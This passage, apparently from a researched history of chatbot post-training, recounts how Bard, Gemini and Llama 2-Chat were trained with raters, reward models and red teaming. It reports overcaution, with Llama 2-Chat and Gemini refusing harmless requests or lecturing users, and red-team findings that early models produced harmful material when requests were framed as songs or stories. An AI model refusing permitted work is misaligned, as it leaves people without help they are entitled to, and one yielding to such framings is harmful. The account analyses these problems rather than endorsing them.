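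Raters did not have to check facts thoroughly when they judged helpfulness. They could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and the deadline for a task could be as short as three minutes, or 70 cents of pay at $14 an hour. In one example, the guidelines treated it as a minor error that an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Another example concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a wrong number could injure someone.

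If Google trained a reward model on such ratings, and raters regularly preferred a smooth answer with a wrong date to a clumsy answer with the right one, the chatbot would learn to favor style over correct dates. Training would not penalize mistakes that raters missed. Raters would catch more mistakes if they had more time per answer or knew the subject. The workers told Alba that they assessed answers on medicine and state law without special expertise.

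Google replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". That could mean that Google used the ratings only to evaluate its models, or that it trained a reward model on them, in which case they would affect Bard's answers indirectly.

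Workers at Accenture wrote answers for Bard instead of rating them. One day they might write a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare, and another day they might correct computer code. They briefly had to review obscene and offensive prompts. After one worker complained to human resources, the company abruptly ended that project for the American team. Some of their counterparts in Manila continued to work on Bard.

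Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, the raters could not ask the researchers questions, such as what to do when the guidelines on drug doses were unclear. They could only leave comments on individual tasks, and they said they didn't know where the answers came from or what happened to their ratings.

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen employee, warned Congress in a May letter that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Appen dismissed six workers in June, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Appen had dismissed them because of their organizing and Stackhouse's letter, and they got their jobs back before the end of the month. Google said it was not their employer and that the suppliers decided pay and working conditions.

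Six people are too few to represent thousands, and those who talked to a reporter were probably among the less satisfied. Their accounts, supported by the documents, are good evidence of how the work was organized but weaker evidence of its quality. To judge quality, it would help to know how often two raters agreed on the same pair of answers. OpenAI had published that figure for InstructGPT, but Alba's report does not include it.

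### Who trained Bard

Product executives and policy staff appear to have written most of the rules. Raghavan wrote the rules for employees rewriting answers. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes a later policy that covered all of the company's generative AI products. The policy prohibits hate speech, harassment, obscenity and help with obtaining dangerous goods, with exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. Answers should also be neutral and based on authoritative facts, or give several points of view. Google drew on its experience with its voice assistant and with the short answers at the top of search results. The update doesn't identify who wrote the policy or how much of it was in force when Bard first went public.

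Contractors and employees supplied the ratings and rewrites. No comparable account exists of who built a reward model for Bard or decided how heavily to penalize a harmful answer. Hsiao was in charge of the product, and Google refocused its voice assistant team on Bard in the spring, but neither fact identifies the people who ran the training.

In the Korean text of the overview, *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전* (2023), James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, thanks the Bard team, Google Research and the colleagues who work on responsible AI. Responsible-AI staff therefore had some part in Bard. He doesn't thank DeepMind, where the people who had trained Sparrow worked, or say what each group did.

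Manyika says that an internal red team of product experts and social scientists deliberately stressed the model to find errors, unfairness and possible harm, and that Google used their findings to keep improving Bard. Such testers influence training by showing developers which answers need correction, but they don't necessarily choose the correction or decide how to weigh it against other aims. Glaese, McAleese and their colleagues made those decisions for Sparrow.

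In one piece of safety work, Google tested for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human, and then limited how far the chatbot could refer to itself as a person or claim human qualities. The progress update doesn't say whether Google did this through training, a filter or standing instructions to the model.

According to Wikipedia, the former Google researcher Jacob Devlin claimed that the company had trained Bard on data from ChatGPT, which Google denied. If Devlin was right, Bard had picked up some of the preferences of OpenAI's raters by imitation, without Google collecting any judgements of its own. One rater told Alba about an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. But raters didn't know which system had written the answers they saw, and this one may have come from a competitor that Google was comparing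 with Bard.

### The decision to release Bard

Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg saw screenshots of the discussion, so there is little doubt that employees gave these warnings, but these few examples don't show how common bad answers were.

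Gennai's group produced the formal risk evaluation. It had already documented general concerns that chatbots could state falsehoods, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. In March, two of the group's reviewers submitted their evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its imminent release. They believed the chatbot wasn't ready despite its safeguards, Communications Today reports.

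Gennai then changed the document. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation and downplayed the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources described the same events as overruling the evaluation. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration".

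She also told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. After adding to the reviewers' list of risks, she passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. The group, she said, found a limited experimental launch appropriate, provided it came with further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

In her published replies, Gennai doesn't deny that the reviewers made a recommendation or that she removed it, and she explains why she thought it should not have been there. The accounts differ on whether she made the risks look smaller or larger, which only the two versions of the document could settle. It also matters whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had advised against the launch. Either they knew and took a risk that their specialists had judged too great, or they approved the launch from a list of risks without learning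 what the people who first assessed them had concluded.

Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, and The New York Times to 15 people from Google and Microsoft combined. WIRED later interviewed more than 50 current and former Google employees, including Hsiao, for a history of the company's response to OpenAI. These are large numbers for reporting on a secretive company, but they include everyone interviewed on any subject. The claim that Gennai deleted the recommendation rests on two people who spoke to The New York Times and may also have spoken to Bloomberg.

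Fox Business' *Former Google employee* (2024) adds detail but is weak evidence because it relies on one anonymous person, who also said that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses. According to this source, reviewers could ask product teams to run tests, but the teams could refuse. The source added that review requests arrived through an online form that sent no alerts, and that many reviewers had no technical background. Google called these "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and said they did not accurately describe how it launched products.

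Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders believed the public might forgive the faults of products labelled "experiments". If Gennai described the procedure correctly, the label also took away the reviewers' right to advise against a launch. In 2020 Google had developed a similar chatbot, Meena, and held it back as too risky, according to three people with knowledge of that decision. Google did release Bard, but it limited the waiting list to people in the United States and Britain, warned users that answers might be inaccurate or offensive, and capped the length of conversations.

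Some staff thought that Google had carried out sufficient checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But employees responsible for the safety and ethics of new products said they had been ordered not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Their complaint was about their power to delay or stop a release, so we can't tell from it whether anyone consulted them months earlier, when Google decided what raters should reward.

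### From LaMDA to PaLM 2

Google changed the model underneath Bard twice in less than two months. Employees had been testing a larger version, nicknamed "Big Bard", since the middle of March. At the end of March Google was planning to move Bard from LaMDA to PaLM, its larger general-purpose model, and on 6 April Fortune (2023) described the upgrade as recent. In May Google switched Bard to PaLM 2 (*PaLM 2 のご紹介*, the Japanese text of the announcement). In April it had also merged Google Brain and DeepMind into the laboratory that would build its next model, Gemini.

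The answers that employees rewrote in February probably remained useful through these changes, because any model can learn to imitate a good answer. A reward model carries over less well. A stronger model makes different mistakes from the ones that raters have already judged, so Google would have needed new comparisons to keep a reward model accurate. This fits the contract workers' statement that their tasks had multiplied and become more complex, although the growing number of AI products would also explain it.

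At its May conference, seven weeks after Bard's limited launch in March, Google opened the chatbot to 180 countries and territories and announced more than 25 products and features that used PaLM 2. Gennai had defended the March decision partly by saying that the launch was small, an argument that could no longer apply after the expansion.

Google tried to test its models with fewer people. In *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, published in May 2023, the company said it had begun using language models to generate attacks on other language models. This made testing faster and broader and freed its safety experts for harder cases.

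In 2023 Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews, over twice as many as before, mostly for generative AI products and features. Google said it reviewed all generative AI projects, but in April employees had described a largely voluntary system to Bloomberg. Either the rule changed during the year or Google and the employees meant different things by a review. Google also said that some product divisions had developed specialized review processes, consistent with the January plan. Google's update does not include the number of reviews that delayed or stopped a product.

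## Meta's generative AI product group and Llama 2, February to July 2023

Meta released a language model called LLaMA on Friday, 24 February 2023, and the following Monday Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI. By July the group had taken LLaMA over from Meta's researchers, trained a successor, and used RLHF to turn it into a chatbot, Llama 2-Chat. The group built a separate reward model for safety and conceded that the chatbot was sometimes too cautious.

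### Three days in February

LLaMA was a research tool. Wagner and Bass (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering*, reported that no Meta product used it and that the company planned to offer it to AI researchers. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and its developers trained it only on publicly available text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth the size. They also tested the models for bias and toxicity, but the released models only predicted text, so anyone who wanted a chatbot had to do the post-training themselves.

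On 27 February, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was creating "a new top-level product group" to "turbocharge" its work on generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, would lead the group and report to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that the group would bring together dozens of employees from across the company. It would start with text chat in WhatsApp and Messenger and image filters in Instagram, and later develop "AI personas". Meta's competitor Snap announced a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology on the same day.

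Meta had published language, image and video models for years, but none had become a product with millions of users. The new group was meant to turn such models into widely used products, according to The Decoder's *Meta chief Zuckerberg creates AI unit for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*. Researchers with longer-term projects stayed outside the group and continued to publish, so Meta now had both FAIR and a product group that trained its own models. This arrangement lasted until 2025.

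The Wall Street Journal spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees about why Meta had fallen behind. As *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* summarizes their accounts, researchers working on language models had trouble getting computing power and engineers, and the available computers often went to individual researchers' pet projects. Anonymous insiders blamed Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who was unenthusiastic about language models. If these accounts are right, the new group gave language models the priority they had lacked at FAIR.

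### How LLaMA changed hands

The two Llama papers record the transfer. The first lists 14 authors under the affiliation "Meta AI", and the second, from July, lists 68 under "GenAI, Meta". Only six people appear on both lists: Hugo Touvron, Thibaut Lavril, Xavier Martinet, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Naman Goyal and Aurelien Rodriguez. The second paper credits four more of the original authors with helping to start the work, which suggests that Llama 2 began with at least some of the first team.

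Some of the others had probably left Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that six of LLaMA's 14 authors had quit or lost their jobs over the previous year, though some of them may have worked on Llama 2 before leaving.

Many of the newcomers had made Galactica, the science model that Meta had withdrawn. Eight of Galactica's nine authors are also credited on the Llama 2 paper, and one of them, Thomas Scialom, was that paper's joint corresponding author with Touvron. So the people who led the chatbot's training had recently been through a public failure.

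The new group largely reused LLaMA's method for the first stage of training, but its preference training was new. In the first stage, it kept the way of splitting text into fragments and most of the model's internal design, used 40% more text, and doubled the length of conversation that the model could take into account. It trained the models on Meta's research supercomputer and the company's production machines. The largest Llama 2 model took about 1.7 million processor hours, compared with roughly 1 million for the largest LLaMA.

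### Written answers and 1.4 million comparisons

The group first trained Llama 2 to imitate good answers. It began with public collections of examples, but many of the collections lacked variety or quality. Results improved when the group replaced millions of these examples with a much smaller set of its own, for which contractors wrote both the prompts and the answers. The group stopped at 27,540 examples, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

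Touvron and colleagues told these writers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. InstructGPT's contractors had put helpfulness first during training. In one of Meta's examples, the prompt asks for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the writer declines and offers constructive feedback.

The researchers then checked 180 human-written answers against the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, so they decided to put more of their effort into having people compare answers. For safety, they switched after only a few thousand written examples because the model's safe answers were already more detailed than the average contractor's.

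For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, and chose the better one. The contractor also rated how much better it was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. It needed new comparisons every week to keep the reward models accurate as the chatbot changed. Meta also used Anthropic's two public collections, which had about 166,000 comparisons between them.

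Contractors compared answers for either helpfulness or safety, with different instructions for each. For safety, they tried to write a prompt that would provoke a bad answer, picked the safer of two answers, and noted whether each was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The team excluded from the reward model's training data every case in which a contractor had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would also find the safer answer better.

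Safety made up a fairly small share of the data. In an experiment on balancing safety and helpfulness, the full set of safety data had about 100,000 samples, compared with 900,000 for helpfulness.

### Why Meta trained two reward models

An answer can score high for helpfulness and low for safety, or the reverse. Touvron and colleagues give two examples, scored from 0 to 1. When a prompt asked how Ponzi schemes operate and how the masterminds set them up, a full explanation scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. When another asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, a polite refusal scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

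A single reward model would have to learn when to favour an explanation and when to favour a refusal, which requires recognizing dangerous prompts as well as good answers. The researchers thought that contradictory examples might interfere with its training, so they trained two models, one mainly on helpfulness comparisons and the other mainly on safety comparisons, with some of the opposite kind mixed into each. Both started as copies of the chatbot so that they would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chatbot might give a high score to an invented fact.

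Separating the reward models helped, more on helpfulness comparisons than on safety ones. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the contractor 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%, not much better than chance. These tests don't include a single reward model trained evenly on everything, so they don't measure how much Meta gained by having two.

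When the preferred answer was safe and the other wasn't, the safety model chose correctly 94% of the time. Its overall accuracy was only 64.5% because most of the safety comparisons were between two safe answers or two unsafe ones, where it was right less than 60% of the time. The researchers had added a term to its training to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. With a cut-off at the middle of the scale, this raised the share of unsafe answers that the model caught from 73% to 90%.

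They also made use of the contractors' four-step scale. Before calculating the error for a pair, Meta subtracted a margin, $m$, from the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{error} = -\log\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)\big)$$

In one version, the margin $m$ was 1 for a "significantly better" answer and 0 for a negligible difference. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the error is about 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. This raised average accuracy on helpfulness modestly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

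### Combining the two scores

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so the team had to decide when each reward model would count. It tagged the prompts that might provoke something unsafe and then used this rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the prompt has no tag. Answer A recommends bleach followed by an acid cleaner, a mixture that gives off poisonous gas. It scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. Answer B recommends a plunger and scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Because A's safety score is below 0.15, its reward is that score, 0.10. B's reward is its helpfulness score, 0.70, so training favours B. If the safety model had mistakenly scored A slightly higher,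 at 0.20, A's reward would have been 0.90 and training would have favoured A.

On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. For unsafe answers above the threshold, training used the safety score only if the prompt was tagged. The Ponzi explanation scored 0.21 for safety, above the threshold, so its reward would be 0.21 on a tagged prompt and 0.98 on an untagged one.

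If a prompt has a tag, helpfulness doesn't count. Answer B would then earn 0.95 and lose to a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.97. Under Meta's guidelines, the chatbot was supposed to do more than refuse. It should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information if possible. But a careful, informative answer to a tagged prompt beats a refusal only if the safety model has learned to score it higher.

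LaMDA also had a safety threshold, but Google used it mostly to discard draft answers as the chatbot responded. Meta applied its threshold during training, to change which answers the chatbot would write.

### From scores to a chatbot

Meta's researchers made five successive versions of the chatbot with RLHF. For the first four, they used rejection sampling. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the sample answers. It produced several for each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained both the largest model and the smaller ones to imitate it.

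At first, each round used only answers from the previous version, and by the third version the chatbot had become worse at writing rhymes. The team solved this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier rounds.

After the fourth version, the team added proximal policy optimization, or PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. In a round of rejection sampling, the chatbot writes all its answers before any training. With PPO, the chatbot writes one answer to each prompt in a small batch, the algorithm adjusts the chatbot, and the adjusted chatbot answers the next batch. Each step took about five and a half minutes for the largest model, and the team ran 200 to 400 steps, so this stage lasted a day or two at most.

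The researchers also penalized the chatbot for drifting away from its starting point, but for the largest model they set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, at only 0.005. They had rescaled the rewards so that these typically varied by about 1. On that scale, becoming a thousand times as likely to give a certain answer reduced the chatbot's reward by about 0.03. Frequent new comparisons may have made such a light penalty workable. The team checked the chatbot against a second reward model, trained on public data, and found no sign that it was learning to score higher on Meta's reward models while its answers got worse.

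Many of the researchers had doubted that reinforcement learning would work. They came from language research, where it was known for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field", and they had preferred to train on written answers. Its results and low cost changed their minds. Contractors differ less in how they judge answers than in how well they write them, and a model trained to imitate their writing picks up their worst answers along with their best.

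The researchers also used safety context distillation, which trained the chatbot to answer as if it had been given a safety instruction. They put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt and saved the chatbot's answer. They then trained the chatbot to give that answer to the prompt alone. For some kinds of risk, the added text also included an outline of a good reply, which further improved the safety scores.

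The technique could make good answers worse. When someone asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the ordinary chatbot said no and explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. After the technique was applied, the chatbot lectured the user about political stereotypes and left out the cartoon. The team therefore used the technique only on dangerous prompts and kept the new answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original.

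### Red teaming and the missing model

More than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside suppliers, tried to get unsafe responses from the chatbot. Some were experts in areas such as cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and responsible AI. They found that early versions often wrote harmful material if the request came as a song or a story, or used positive and empowering language. Some versions called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway.

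The team used these conversations to train the next version of the chatbot and its reward models. It measured progress by the number of successful attacks a tester could find in an hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the smallest model. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the attacks that had worked before.

Meta released models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained one with 34 billion and included it in the paper's tests, but delayed its release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". The group evidently treated red teaming as a condition for release. It also seems to have had a schedule that it wouldn't change for one model.

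To compare the finished chatbot with others, the researchers collected 1,974 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, 623 of them multi-turn conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat had about as many violations as its best competitors, or fewer. ChatGPT and Falcon, an open model, came next, followed by two other open models, MPT and Vicuna. The raters' scores for Llama 2-Chat agreed closely.

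Touvron and colleagues warn that the prompts behind this ranking couldn't cover everything, that the raters' judgements were subjective, and that the standards were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat. The bias is a serious problem because Meta had trained its chatbot to follow its own content standards and then judged other developers' chatbots by them. A competitor with a different but defensible policy on medical advice, for example, would lose points. Close agreement among raters doesn't rule out this bias, since they could all be applying the same slanted standard.

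Llama 2-Chat did worst on advice that calls for a qualified professional, partly because it sometimes omitted the disclaimer that it wasn't one. All the chatbots tended to do worse in longer conversations. Falcon benefited from giving answers of only a sentence or two, which were less likely to contain anything unsafe but also less likely to be useful.

Llama 2 also improved on tests designed by other researchers. On a standard test of toxic language, the largest model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time before post-training and 0.01% afterwards. On another test, the share of its answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50% to 64%, compared with 78% for ChatGPT.

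### False refusals

The researchers tested whether safety data made the chatbot less useful by training six versions of it with the same amount of helpfulness data and different amounts of safety data, from none to all of it. More safety data greatly improved the answers to dangerous prompts and hardly changed the average helpfulness score.

The chatbot's replies to certain harmless prompts changed in ways the average did not show. In one prompt, the user asks the chatbot to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who thinks pineapple on it is an abomination, and then invites her out for a slice. When trained on half the safety data, the chatbot accepted and complained at length about Hawaiian pizza. When trained on all of it, the chatbot turned down the invitation and objected to the word "abomination", and the helpfulness score for its reply fell from 0.81 to 0.04. This version also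 treated a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, as a question about sex.

The team trained a classifier to detect refusals and used it to count refusals of harmless requests. As the amount of safety data increased, the rate of these false refusals on ordinary prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that the team wrote to include alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The chatbot seems to have learned to associate words like "bomb" with refusal, sometimes regardless of what the user wanted.

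Which figure matters more depends on the product. If people mostly ask for recipes and birthday poems, the 0.05% rate is closer to their experience. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder will often use alarming words. The researchers invented the difficult prompts to test the boundary, so the 27% rate doesn't describe typical use, but it does indicate who the extra caution would hurt.

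Touvron and colleagues wrote that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far" and that the chatbot might decline requests or add too many warnings. The experiment with six versions can't show how much the reward rule contributed to this, because the researchers trained those versions by imitation. But the rule ignores helpfulness on tagged prompts, so it may have made the problem worse. Meta worked on false refusals again with Llama 3 in 2024.

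Despite this caution, the largest version of Llama 2-Chat did about as well as ChatGPT with raters overall. In a test of about 4,000 prompts, they preferred it to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called it a tie 31.5% of the time. The prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks, and the researchers ran ChatGPT with Meta's standing instructions, which stressed safety. When they removed those instructions, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44%.

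### Who did the safety work

Unlike the Sparrow paper, which lists contributors by task, the Llama 2 paper sorts them by seniority, as leaders, "core contributors" and "contributors". Readers therefore can't tell who built the safety reward model or chose the threshold of 0.15. The list does show that Llama 2 came from the product group and that Al-Dahle, whom the paper thanks for his leadership, was in charge.

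Several Llama 2 authors had studied bias and harm before. Eric Michael Smith, Adina Williams and Melanie Kambadur co-wrote a 2022 paper that used a long list of terms for groups of people to find bias in language models. Kambadur was one of Llama 2's managers, and Smith was a core contributor. Saghar Hosseini had published work on measuring how language models represent different groups. By background, these four were closer to responsible-AI staff than to alignment researchers.

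Their earlier research appears in the parts of the paper that evaluate the model and its training text. The team used the 2022 list of terms to count how often the training text mentioned different groups, and it tested the model for toxicity with a version of the test that Hosseini and her colleagues had cleaned up. It also found that among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". The four may also have worked on the reward models, but nothing in the paper connects them to that task.

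The red team had 21 organizers. Four of them, Dan Bikel, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Pushkar Mishra and Rashi Rungta, were also authors on the paper, all in the most junior of its three author categories. They connected the testing to the training, because the group trained its models on the red team's conversations, whereas Bard's reviewers had assessed a finished model.

The Llama 2 paper cites work by Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau on making chatbots safe, but neither is an author. Jason Weston, who had written with them on the subject, and Joelle Pineau of FAIR commented on a draft. The acknowledgements don't mention Meta's Responsible AI organization, which the company broke up that November, but some of the people with responsible AI expertise who took part in the red teaming may have come from it.

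One group at Meta therefore did most of the work on the four tasks. Its researchers wrote the safety instructions, using risk categories from earlier studies. Contractors supplied the ratings, and a team of Meta employees organized their work and checked its quality. The researchers built the reward models and did the training. The paper thanks colleagues in law, policy, communications, marketing and privacy for their guidance on the release but doesn't identify who made the decision.

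### Product pressure and safety training

Llama 2-Chat is good evidence that a product group trying to catch up with ChatGPT need not neglect safety training. The group paid for a large set of safety comparisons, built a safety reward model whose score could override the helpfulness score, and accepted some loss of usefulness as a result. LLaMA, which came from the research laboratory FAIR, had none of this. FAIR had offered it to researchers to build on, so it had less need for safety training than a group making a chatbot for the public.

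A company with well-known brands also has a selfish reason to use safety training against embarrassing answers. An offensive answer can end up in the news, as Meta knew from Galactica, while a user who gets an unnecessary refusal will usually just try another question. The company has less incentive to fix problems that users can't see, such as confident false statements, and Llama 2-Chat remained behind ChatGPT on those.

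The group was much less cautious with the base models it built the chatbot on, which it released for research and commercial use without any safety tuning. It had also chosen not to remove toxic material from their training text. It argued that this would make the models better at tasks such as detecting hate speech and reduce the number of examples needed for safety tuning, and that filtering might erase some groups of people from the data. Touvron and colleagues told developers to use these models only after significant safety tuning of their own. Meta had an acceptable use policy and a guide to responsible use, but the 70-billion-parameter base model that developers could download produced toxic text in 24.6% of the test cases.

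## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind and the first Gemini, April 2023 to February 2024

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, which trained Gemini, the model that replaced PaLM 2 in Google's chatbot. About two thirds of the people who had worked on Sparrow also worked on Gemini, and one of them led the human data team. A product team continued to run the chatbot. In February 2024 Google had to stop the chatbot from generating images of people, because a correction meant to make its images more diverse had produced historical figures of the wrong race.

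### The merger

Brain was part of Google Research. Its researchers had developed the transformer, the design behind both ChatGPT and Bard. DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People at Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). The Next Web reported that the two units had also become rivals.

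Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, became head of the merged laboratory. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams. Sundar Pichai put him in charge of the most important technical projects. The first was a series of multimodal models, later named Gemini, which handle pictures and sound as well as text.

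The two groups had planned a joint model before the merger. Hassabis wrote in a note to staff that he, Pichai, Dean and James Manyika had been coordinating for months, and argued that the work now had to move faster, with simpler decision-making (Google DeepMind, 2023). Pichai's reason for the merger was that pooling talent and computing power would "significantly accelerate" progress. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis later argued more bluntly that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects at once.

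Hassabis also promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but his note gives few details about how. He announced a vice president of product, Eli Collins, and a new scientific board to oversee research, but no similar appointment for safety. One of the five people choosing the board's members was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had written with Leike and Martic in 2017 about learning from human feedback.

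Google Research, now under Manyika, kept its work on responsible AI, so the merger left some of Google's responsible-AI researchers outside the unit that would train the company's most important model. DeepMind had its own ethics and safety staff, and the merged laboratory had such staff review Gemini.

### A laboratory's model in a product team's app

Google kept the training of its chatbot model separate from the work of turning it into products, whereas Meta had given both jobs to one product group. Hassabis's laboratory trained the Gemini model, while Sissie Hsiao, who had run Bard, remained in charge of the app. Her team joined the laboratory later in 2024. Her title became vice president and general manager of Gemini app and Speech, according to Quartz. In *Gemini*, the model's technical report, Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) thank Hsiao for her support but don't list her among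 the hundreds of contributors.

The division wasn't absolute. Anil and colleagues call Gemini a "cross-Google effort", with members from Google Research, the cloud business and several other parts of the company. According to the longer 2024 edition of *Gemini*, Google made the chatbot app's models by applying "specialized post-training" to the same base models that it adapted separately for software developers. Other software in the app filtered and ranked answers and connected the chatbot to tools such as Google Maps.

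Neither edition identifies the people who did the app's post-training. If some of them worked for Hsiao, product staff still helped shape the chatbot's behavior, even though a research laboratory had built the underlying model.

Google introduced Gemini in December 2023 and put a mid-sized version, Gemini Pro, into Bard. In February 2024 it renamed Bard as Gemini and began selling access to the largest version, Ultra, as Gemini Advanced.

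### Training on Google's own content policy

It's unclear whether Google used RLHF for the first Bard. It did use RLHF for Gemini, after first training the model to imitate good answers. In one test on questions about images, raters preferred an app model trained with RLHF to one trained only by imitation, by an average of 0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

Gemini's reward model had several outputs, and Anil and colleagues describe combining scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety in a weighted sum. In its simplest form, this is

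$$R = w_{\text{help}}\, r_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{fact}}\, r_{\text{fact}} + w_{\text{safe}}\, r_{\text{safe}}$$

where each $r$ is a score and each $w$ is a weight that the developers choose.

Under Meta's rule for Llama 2-Chat, a very low safety score replaced the helpfulness score. In a weighted sum, a high helpfulness score can make up for a low safety score. In the earlier blocked-drain example, the dangerous answer scored 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and the answer recommending a plunger scored 0.70 and 0.95. Leaving out factuality and giving the other two scores weights of 0.5 each, the dangerous answer gets 0.50 and the plunger answer gets 0.825. The dangerous answer wins only if helpfulness has more than about 81% of the weight. Google didn't publish its weights, so outsiders can't tell how heavily Gemini's training penalized harmful answers.

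For the safety part, the team listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech, medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. Policy experts and engineers wrote requests that might provoke each type, and language models generated more. The team then compared Gemini's answers to find where it did badly.

To correct these weaknesses, the team needed more good answers than people could easily write. It borrowed loosely from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles. Google used the wording of its content policy as the principles. For example, if a user asked which party deserved to win an election and the first draft of the answer recommended one, the team would show a language model the draft and a policy passage about neutrality. The model would revise the draft and choose between several candidate answers, and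 Gemini would learn to imitate the chosen one.

This made the content policy more important. Bard's raters had to read their guidelines and apply them within minutes, and each could interpret them differently. For Gemini, Google used the text of the policy directly to produce training examples. That is more consistent, but a badly drafted sentence in the policy could affect many examples before anyone noticed.

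Anil and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the technique dealt with most of the harmful text they had identified in Gemini Pro, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. They also report that raters judged Gemini Pro's answers safer than PaLM 2's in 68.5% of comparisons, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to measure the effect of one technique.

People still supplied some of the safety training. Raters compared answers to harmful requests, and their preferences went into the data for the general reward model. Experts in different countries identified local topics, because the groups likely to be targets of hate speech differ between Japan and the United States. The team also found that text-only safety examples did little good when a harmful request included a picture, and it created separate examples for those requests.

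Refusals remained a problem. The 2024 edition notes that "I cannot help with that because it violates X policy" is harmless but unhelpful. In one of its examples, a user asks for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard wrote the page. Gemini called the idea "ethically questionable", recommended reading NASA, and added some advice in case the page was satire. Google labels Gemini's answer "safer and more helpful". It is probably safer, but Bard's would have been more helpful to a teacher who wanted an example of misinformation for a lesson.

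Google also used post-training to make Gemini more accurate, which reduced the share of inaccurate answers to a set of factual questions from 7.9% to 3.4%. Annotators checked these answers by hand, which the contract raters on Google's earlier AI products often had no time to do. On a set of questions with no valid answer, such as those containing a false premise, Gemini Pro acknowledged the difficulty about 69% of the time, up from 0% without this training.

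### Review before the launch

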